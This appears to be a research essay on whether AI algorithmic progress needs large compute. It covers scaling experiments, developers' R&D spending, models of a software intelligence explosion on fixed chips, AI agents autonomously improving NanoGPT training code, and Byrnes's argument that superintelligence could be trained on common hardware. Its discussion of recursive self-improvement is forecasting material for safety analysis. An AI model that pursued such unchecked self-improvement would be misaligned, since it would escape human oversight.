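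Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that AlexNet was built on two GPUs. He said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which would equal about two of today's. That estimate is, if anything, too high, since 64 of the paper's chips come to about two-thirds of one H100 at the speed Barnett gives for them. Sutskever also suggested that the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1 didn't need the most compute in the world.

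Sutskever distinguished between having an idea and convincing people of it. He thought researchers in the 1990s had some pretty good ideas but had only enough compute for very small demonstrations, which persuaded nobody. Patel suggested that the transformer, too, became the standard only as people validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that building the best possible system takes much more compute than testing an idea.

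Sutskever has an interest in the question. He was explaining why the $3 billion his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised was enough, though its largest rivals had raised much more. He had put far more weight on compute in 2017, when OpenAI was looking for money to buy hardware. In an email dated 12 June 2017, the same date Barnett gives for the transformer paper, he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

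In another email, from July 2017, Sutskever wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He argued that researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads if experiments take longer, and use a bigger model if they take less time. He called this a fact about human psychology more than about AI. On this view, the ideas people can find depend on how much compute they can use in about a week, and that amount grows as chips improve. One H100 at peak speed can do 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP in ten days, more than twenty times the compute used for the whole transformer paper.

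### When small results carry over

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined why scaling laws fitted to small models have such a bad reputation. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the results and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The decisive factor was how thoroughly they tuned the settings, such as the learning rate:

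| Combinations of settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | A clear law, but poor predictions |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other choices, such as how to count parameters, mattered much less. Small models need so much tuning because their loss is more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. The smaller model needs sixteen tries to reach 73%.

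Testing algorithms on small models takes little compute, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so about 65,000 of these runs use as much compute as training one model with a billion parameters.

Lourie and colleagues tested the approach on a question that researchers had worked on for nearly three years: whether a transformer should normalise the signal before or after each layer. They trained about 1,500 models of three sizes, with up to 134 million parameters. They calculate that this took less compute than training a billion-parameter model five times. At all three sizes, normalising before each layer worked better and was easier to tune. Developers eventually settled on the same design.

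The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the answer, and the experiment wouldn't have settled the question by itself. When they extrapolated the two scaling laws separately, the design that lost at small scale eventually overtook the other. It stayed behind only if they assumed that both had the same irreducible loss. Estimates of irreducible loss from small models are very unreliable, as Lourie and colleagues found when they fitted the same law to different samples of runs. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged far beyond it. Small experiments can therefore show which method is better over the next order of magnitude or so in model size, but not which is better at a million times the compute.

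The approach also works only for changes to the model. If two models learn from the same data, the one with the lower loss is generally more capable. Loss can't be used this way to compare models trained on different data, and a small model's benchmark scores are too erratic to use instead. This excludes a lot of progress, since better data may have contributed more than better recipes to recent gains on benchmarks.

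### Why more compute makes some methods obvious

In Forethought's example of an undiscovered transformer, even a very bad implementation would win at today's scale. At a smaller scale, a bad first attempt might lose. Suppose a well-built version of some new method has a gain of 1.2 at 10^18 FLOP, the gain grows with the sixth root of compute, and a crude version achieves only half of it:

| Compute | Gain of a good version | Gain of a crude version |
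|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 | 6 |

A crude version of a new method might lose to the standard method at 10^18 FLOP, where most people would drop the idea, but win easily at 10^24 (the numbers are invented). Forethought describes this as compute replacing some of the "research taste" researchers would otherwise need. If so, a method like this gets harder to keep undiscovered as researchers get more compute.

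Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are less sensitive to their settings. This strengthens the argument, because a hasty first attempt with a larger model should come closer to the best the method can do.

How much this matters depends on how steeply gains grow with compute. A hundredfold increase in compute raised the gain that Chen and colleagues measured only from 1.30 to 1.55. When a gain grows this slowly, a researcher with a fixed budget is probably better off running a hundred experiments at the lower level of compute than one at the higher. Forethought's argument is strongest for the rare method whose advantage grows as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, though people noticed even the transformer at very small scale.

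### What developers spend on experiments

The leading companies act as if research needs a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&amp;D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
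|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before going public. For OpenAI, Epoch AI combined reports of the company's compute expenses with its own estimates of training costs. The shares are rough, and MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of one video model, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

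The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These shares of spending probably overstate the share of FLOP that went to research, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

Even so, all the experiments in the 36 papers Barnett catalogued add up to only about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a six-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training. Repeating them would cost about $4 million, at chip prices and efficiencies in the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than a thousand times as much on research and development compute, excluding final training runs. Some of the difference is failed experiments and large-scale confirmations that Barnett couldn't count, and some is work unrelated to finding pretraining algorithms, but nobody outside the company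 knows the proportions.

The spending has continued to grow. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, for all purposes, including serving customers.

None of this shows that the ideas required so much compute. A company racing its competitors will pay for an experiment that saves it a month, even if a slower and cheaper route exists. One of Josephson's critics guessed that if a company kept its researchers but lost four-fifths of its compute, its algorithmic progress would be about half as fast. This guess illustrates how compute could be very valuable for research without being strictly required.

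### Inventing, recognising and scaling up

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "discovery" for three steps. Inventing an idea can take very little compute, as it did for the transformer. Josephson's evidence is mostly about the later steps.

A researcher needs enough compute to tell whether a new idea beats a well-tuned rival. A few chips are enough if the gain is large, but if it is only a factor of 1.2 and may not last, the researcher needs hundreds of small runs or a few large ones, and might still be wrong. Judgement can partly make up for a lack of compute. Sutskever told Patel that a "top-down belief" about how AI should work keeps him going when an experiment fails, because the cause may just be a bug. Such a belief can also keep a researcher working on a bad idea for years.

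Making an idea work at scale is the step that most clearly needs a lot of compute. Introducing rotary position encoding took about 10^20 FLOP. Adjusting it for long texts, in a later paper that Llama 3's developers drew on, took 100 times as much. Mixture of experts also needed years of further engineering.

Once someone has done all three steps, others can skip much of the work. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns from the leaders would therefore be expected to use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude models. But Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's, and with only three companies to compare, the evidence for this kind of saving is still weak.

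## Whether AI that improves its own algorithms would stall on fixed compute

AI systems do a growing share of the research that only people used to do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems find better algorithms, and those algorithms produce AI systems that are even better at research, progress might speed up without any new chips. Such acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion, and it could only happen if algorithms can advance a long way without more compute.

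### The condition for an explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because ideas tend to get harder to find.

They state the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Three elasticities form the loop: how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve, how much more research gets done when AI is more capable, and how much algorithms improve when more research gets done. The last one, the return to research, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1.

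To take invented numbers, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before (a return to research of 1), and the first doubling takes 12 months. If that doubling makes AI good enough to speed up research 2.5-fold, the second takes 12 × 2 / 2.5 = 9.6 months. If research speeds up only 1.6-fold, the second takes 15 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months, if each doubling speeds up research 2.5-fold | Months, if each doubling speeds up research 1.6-fold |
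|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.6 | 15 |
| Third | 7.7 | 19 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 23 |
| Tenth | 1.6 | 89 |

The elasticities multiply to 1.32 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. AI speeds up its own development in both cases, but ten doublings take four and a half years in the first and 33 years in the second.

Taken literally, the first case leads to infinitely many doublings within five years, so the pattern would have to break down before then. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition. Progress accelerates only while a "reproduction number", the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, exceeds 1, and it can later fall below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute speeds up progress but doesn't move the system across this threshold. In the example, enough compute to halve the first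 doubling time to six months would halve all the later ones too, but the second case would still slow down.

Published estimates of the return to research are close to 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The last two come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who measured research effort by the number of published papers. They warn that research also requires compute, which they estimate makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If compute is fixed, only the remaining third can grow. On a standard assumption about how compute and research effort combine, this divides every estimate by three, to well below 1.

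### Too little compute for experiments

How much a shortage of compute would hurt depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A million AI researchers might get by with the existing chips if they planned experiments better and ran smaller ones. Or they might spend most of their time waiting for results. (They would also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.)

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute in research. If σ is 1 or more, extra labour can raise research output without limit. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling set by the amount of compute. If σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone adds nothing.

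Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when the price of compute fell steeply relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to a 1% fall in compute's relative price by raising compute per employee by more than 1%, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

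They then repeated the analysis assuming that research needs near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the company's training runs. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour almost useless without more experiments.

The two results disagree because they measure the price of compute in different units. Companies were spending a growing share of their research money on compute. Each FLOP was getting cheaper relative to labour, so by that measure companies appear to have been substituting compute for labour. But each near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive because training runs grew so fast. If companies spent a larger share on compute even as its price rose, labour probably can't replace it.

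Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two, and their 27 observations, one per company and year, could hardly support a choice. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Ho and Whitfill suggest a better test, which is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much they discover.

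If the second estimate is right, a software intelligence explosion is very unlikely. It would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would set one off. A value of σ slightly below 1 is much less restrictive. In a Forethought note, Davidson calculates how much faster software could improve if AI labour were unlimited but compute stayed fixed:

| σ | Maximum speed-up |
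|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Estimates of σ for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, since unlimited brilliant researchers could optimise all the code, design far better experiments and stop the bad ones early. This is a judgement that someone who thinks machine learning is mostly trial and error could reasonably reject. Davidson prefers a σ between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the same formula gives a tenfold speed-up for a thousand times as much labour and a 20-fold speed-up for 100,000 times as much. The acceleration would start, and fixed compute would limit it later.

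Davidson also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Scale-dependence weakens this reply. An algorithm that makes a full training run 30 times as efficient but a small experiment twice as efficient only doubles the number of small experiments. If useful experiments must use a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute, better algorithms don't increase their number.

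### Too little compute for training

Even if experiments are no obstacle and AI researchers find an excellent algorithm, somebody still has to train a model with it. If the algorithm's advantage appears only in training runs larger than the chips allow, the new model is no better at research than the old one, and self-improvement stalls.

Under the extreme formula introduced earlier, capability = min(A, T) × T, this happens as soon as the quality of the algorithms, A, reaches the training compute, T. One of the three elasticities then drops to zero, which makes their product zero however good AI is at research.

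If A reached T after three doublings in the example's fast case, research would by then be 15.6 times as fast as at the start, so the fourth doubling would still take only 6.1 months. But that doubling would not make AI more capable, so the fifth would take 12.3 months and the sixth 24.6. Fixed compute would stop the explosion in this case, but only after capability had risen eightfold.

The measured slowdown is less extreme than the formula implies. Forethought calculated from the LSTM experiments that fixed compute lengthened the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency only from about 7 months to about 13. If that carried over to today's models, the return to research would fall by almost half, enough to push most published estimates of it below 1, even before allowing for a shortage of experiments.

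Training also takes time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names months-long training runs as one of two main obstacles, along with compute for experiments, and argues that there are plausible ways around both. On a fixed stock of chips, shorter runs mean less training compute for each model. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between a discovery and its use in a new AI model, the effect of an improvement can double no faster than about every ten months, however fast the research goes.

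### Putting numbers on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop is already strong enough. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They put the growth of both algorithmic progress and research effort at about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher on the index, and they assumed that tenfold better algorithms would raise scores by the same amount. With these values, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

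For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped them up about fourfold, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold speed-up.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high. The estimate also covers only people's own tasks, which are just part of what research requires. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the entire fourfold increase had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. So the calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but poor evidence about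 how strong it is now.

The 15% threshold holds only if algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. If the return to research with fixed compute were lower by the ratio of 7 months to 13 months, the threshold would rise to about 29%.

Tadepalli's more recent model, from October 2026, separates two things that have to improve: the share of research tasks AI can do, and the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The first seems to be improving fast enough. The second is very close to the threshold, with a return of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure is not a probability.

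The model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers. Tadepalli says it doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training, the two bottlenecks at issue here. The return of 1.07 comes from dividing efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, by staff growth, about 2.4-fold. Companies' compute was also growing quickly, and if that contributed to the efficiency gain, the return with fixed compute would be lower.

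### AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

A more direct approach is to let AI agents work on an algorithm and measure how much they improve it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave six models the record program of March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds, to improve (METR 2026). Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments. METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes humans very roughly $2,500, or 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human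 would have achieved the same improvement and below which the agent is better value.

The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could reproduce when it repeated the measurements. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of those gains. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost. At $1,000 per 1% improvement, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

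Cunningham and colleagues describe the agents' performance as roughly levelling off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. The curves for the newer models hadn't gone completely flat, but each further gain required doubling the budget, whereas human contributors kept gaining about 1% for every $2,500. This is a sign of a weak loop, but not much evidence of a compute bottleneck. The agents had 32 chips and spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, mostly adjusting settings. One of the two human contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each of them had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records.

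Newer models have done better on a related task. METR's test left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted. Prime Intellect has tested all three on another version of the contest, in which entrants mainly change the optimizer and its settings to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the record from the human best of 2,990 steps to 2,930 in May 2026. In August, the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reported 153 runs with 18 models, of which Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. It had reached only 3,010 after the first 24 hours and made the rest of its progress over the following week.

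These returns clearly didn't level off after a day. Prime Intellect's results can't be converted into expenditure horizons, because they measure progress in steps instead of time and there is no estimate of what the same progress would have cost with human labour. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods found this way would necessarily work in real model training.

The agents used a lot of compute to find their ideas. The two in the May experiment carried out about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 chip-hours. At the chips' peak speed, that is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times the compute used for the experiments in the transformer paper. A large developer could easily afford this. But an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips would require AI that replaces experiments with thought, and these agents mostly relied on experiments in place of thought.

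### Forecasts with slower compute growth

A slowdown in compute growth is more likely in the near future than a complete stop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while OpenAI's compute also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

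They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

These forecasts can't show that a software intelligence explosion would stall, because the model rules one out by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues state that algorithmic progress in the model depends on experimental compute, not on human or AI labour. With compute fixed, algorithms in the model would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

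Newer data also count against the assumption of steady growth. According to Tadepalli, METR's updated figures show the time horizon doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. The forecasts are most useful for showing what happens if compute is the bottleneck in research.

### Research that adapts to fixed compute

Nearly all the evidence on scale-dependence comes from years when compute was growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain the pattern. Developers who expect ten times the compute in two years look for algorithms that will work well with it, and have little reason to look for ones that work best in small runs. With less compute, they also couldn't have tested the large-scale algorithms. If compute stopped growing, or if someone told an AI system to improve itself on a fixed number of chips, research might turn to methods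 that get more out of small training runs, as some academic groups already do.

Davidson makes a similar point about labour and compute. Long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, possibly because businesses eventually reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Reorganising takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

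The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence that algorithmic progress can continue on fixed compute, since its contributors have always worked towards a goal with fixed hardware. Most of their early gains came from existing techniques developed elsewhere. Since January 2025, however, METR considers most of the contributions original, and together they cut the training time by 57%, with no single one worth more than 8%. A 1% improvement took about as much work when the record was 1.5 minutes as when it was 3, so ideas weren't getting noticeably harder to find. METR doubts that this would last over a wider range. Contributors also only have to reach the same modest loss with less compute, whereas an explosion would require ever better models from the same compute. Techniques that help with the first may not help with the second.

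Forethought raises a different possibility, that some algorithms are available only to developers with enough compute to use them. An explosion that began when developers could do training runs of 10^32 FLOP might draw on many methods that are unavailable at 10^27. The historical record would then be a poor guide to how far software could improve, because it covers only methods that worked at smaller scales. A loop that stalls on today's chips might run much further with 100,000 times as many.

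## Whether a new kind of algorithm could need little compute

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn to do original science within a few decades. If it does this with a modest amount of computation, then some algorithm can reach general intelligence on modest compute, regardless of the scaling laws for transformers. Somebody who found that algorithm, or one about as efficient, might be able to run it on hardware that is already common. This is the most serious objection to the danger claim, which covers every possible algorithm, and Steven Byrnes has worked it out in some detail.

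### Byrnes's argument

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes asks how much compute it would take to run an AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate is for three years after the method becomes widely known, when engineers have had time to make it efficient. With some additions from *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the argument has five premises:

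1. The brain's own computation is an upper bound on what an AGI needs, given the right algorithm.
2. The brain does no more than about 10^14 useful operations per second.
3. The information it stores would fit on an ordinary computer.
4. Its learning algorithm is simple enough for a small team to work out.
5. Learning takes only a few tens of times as much computation as a year of adult work.

Byrnes bases the second premise on the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. An average synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so the brain carries 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second, and Byrnes allows one FLOP for each. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card in January 2023, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes considers 10^14 very conservative, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns wouldn't have to imitate its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers by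 simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, but multiplying them directly is far quicker. He guesses that not imitating neurons could reduce the compute needed by a further factor of 100, but admits that he doesn't justify the number.

For the third premise, Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, partly by comparing the language areas of the cortex with GPT-3. In 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the information in a brain might not fit on the card under the new estimate.

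To support the fourth premise, Byrnes points out that about 25,000 genes specify the whole human body, including the brain. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and people with the same brain design later invented farming and rockets. He thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, which nobody has yet worked out.

The fifth premise is about training. A human brain does about 20 times as much computation growing up to be a 20-year-old engineer as it does in a year of work. One estimate for AI puts the same ratio at several hundred million, but Byrnes believes it was extrapolated from language models. If the ratio for AGI is closer to the human one, people who can afford to run an AGI can probably afford to train one.

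Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AGI at human speed, and an 85% chance that one on sale in 2033 could run it at no less than a fifth of human speed. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that training would take about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is slightly less than it took to pretrain MobileLLM-R1, the small reasoning model described earlier. If so, tens of thousands of organisations and individuals could train a superintelligence from scratch.

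### A lifetime of computation

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain doing 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations in that time. The largest known training run used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which is 9,400 times as much. Ordinary leading models also use far more than the brain's 30-year total. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. That upper limit is a thousand times the brain's total. Running 10^23 FLOP would cost about $170,000 at the hourly price Karpathy paid for H100 chips, if the chips ran at half their peak speed.

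One gaming card would need 38 years to do it. Running an AGI on a gaming PC is therefore more plausible than training one there, unless training takes much less than a human lifetime of computation. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At peak speed, ten H100s would do 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 23 days, so his figures are roughly consistent.

How much computation the brain does is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Across that range, a lifetime's worth varies from trivial to impossible:

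| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 30 years | Lifetimes in the largest known training run | Time on 100 H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 94,000 | 28 hours |
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 10^23 | 9,400 | 12 days |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 940 | 4 months |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 9 | 32 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.001 | 300,000 years |

A mid-sized company could afford the training at 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^17, only the largest developers could, and the brain would no longer be evidence that AGI is possible on common hardware. But these are estimates of how much compute would be enough, and a better algorithm than the brain's might need less. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for human-level AI, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes speculates that the forecasters were imagining a scaled-up version of existing methods, which could well need that much.

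### Memory and data movement

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. Carlsmith warns that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in simulating brains, and mentions a researcher who couldn't store 10,000 terabytes of synapse data and so had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every step of the simulation.

One commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post quantified the objection. GPUs reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Reading the synapses one by one would avoid the wasted arithmetic but require moving about 10^14 bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 can move only 10^12. By this estimate, running one brain would take 100 of these GPUs. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about brains and AI, argues that training an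 AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs, also because of memory.

Byrnes replies that these calculations estimate the compute needed to copy the brain's wiring, when an algorithm only needs to copy what the brain does. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so a fact used in 1,000 computations may need 1,000 synapses. A computer can store the fact once and look it up. He also doubts that the brain gets more thinking out of each operation than existing AI does. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 operations. Byrnes estimates that running GPT-3 forwards and backwards on one token takes a tenth as many, while the 6 × N × D rule gives about a third. Treating a token as a thought is a very loose comparison, but on either figure the brain doesn't get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does.

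Nobody can settle this without knowing the algorithm. The objection greatly weakens the claim about a single gaming PC, but it weakens the broader argument much less, because many companies and some universities could pay for a thousand rented H100s, which cost about $3,000 an hour at Karpathy's price.

### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so counting only one lifetime might leave out most of the training. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), written partly in response to Byrnes, argues that people learn quickly because they already know so much. It describes a 2018 experiment in which people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised objects such as ladders and monsters so that players couldn't recognise them, players took over 20 minutes.

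But people learn what a ladder is during childhood, which the 10^23 already includes. The count leaves out only what they inherit, and that has to fit in the genome. The genome's three billion base pairs, at two bits each, come to 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of them have anything to do with the brain. Evolution used an enormous amount of trial and error to discover the design, but researchers who understood the design wouldn't have to repeat that search. Whether they can find it without a comparable search is a very open question.

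*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* makes the better argument that learning from little data is different from learning with little compute. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, beats the human baseline on the median Atari game after about two hours of play. It does so by planning with a learned model of the game and reusing old experience, which takes extra computation for every minute played. Larger networks also generally need fewer examples, which may be why the brain, with around 150 trillion synapses, learns from little data. On this account, better data efficiency mostly requires more compute, and training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer GPU.

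Byrnes answered in the comments that data efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting low compute requirements. He relies on the estimate of how much computation the brain does, which already includes every synapse. The margin of three orders of magnitude is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a thousand gaming cards are equivalent to at most a few hundred H100s. The article also allows that an AGI might run on a consumer GPU once someone had trained it on larger hardware.

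### Sudden or gradual arrival

If a method this good were possible, we might expect somebody to have found it by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has long argued that powerful AI will arrive gradually, with slightly worse versions coming first. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be so profitable, but some simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, could have come many years earlier.

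He also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not found by 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and he thinks the algorithm could be the same. Byrnes expects people to discover it, using language models as research aids comparable to a search engine. If AI systems discover it themselves, this may well happen first at a company that already has a lot of compute.

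Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more careful version of Christiano's objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that people will have a weaker version of the new method, perhaps combined with language models, before they have the complete one, and that this weaker version will first become useful when run at massive scale. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

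Suppose the first useful version is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, as in one of Greenblatt's examples. On Byrnes's estimate of the brain, it would need 10^26 FLOP to learn what a person learns in 30 years, a training run only the largest developers can afford. If its efficiency then improved threefold a year, it would match the brain's in about six years, or three at tenfold a year. Those rates come from language models, and AI researchers working on the problem could make much faster progress.

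Byrnes expects a far shorter gap between the method's first impressive results and superintelligence, with zero to 30 person-years of research taking at most about two years. He reasons that language models already do so much that a half-finished version of the new method would attract little attention. By the time it could do something they can't, it would be nearly complete.

Another commenter found this hard to reconcile with how the brain evolved. Evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful innovations. If there are 20 and researchers have found five, they should have something that partly works. The commenter conceded that one of the 20 might provide most of the value. In reply, someone compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine part by part. Engineers developed the original gradually,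 but the copy may not run until the last part is in place.

Evidence from Go supports both sides. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing itself, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to beyond the best in roughly 25 hours of training. But as Greenblatt points out, Go programs had taken many years to pass through the range of human skill, and some that were only slightly weaker than the best players relied partly on imitating people.

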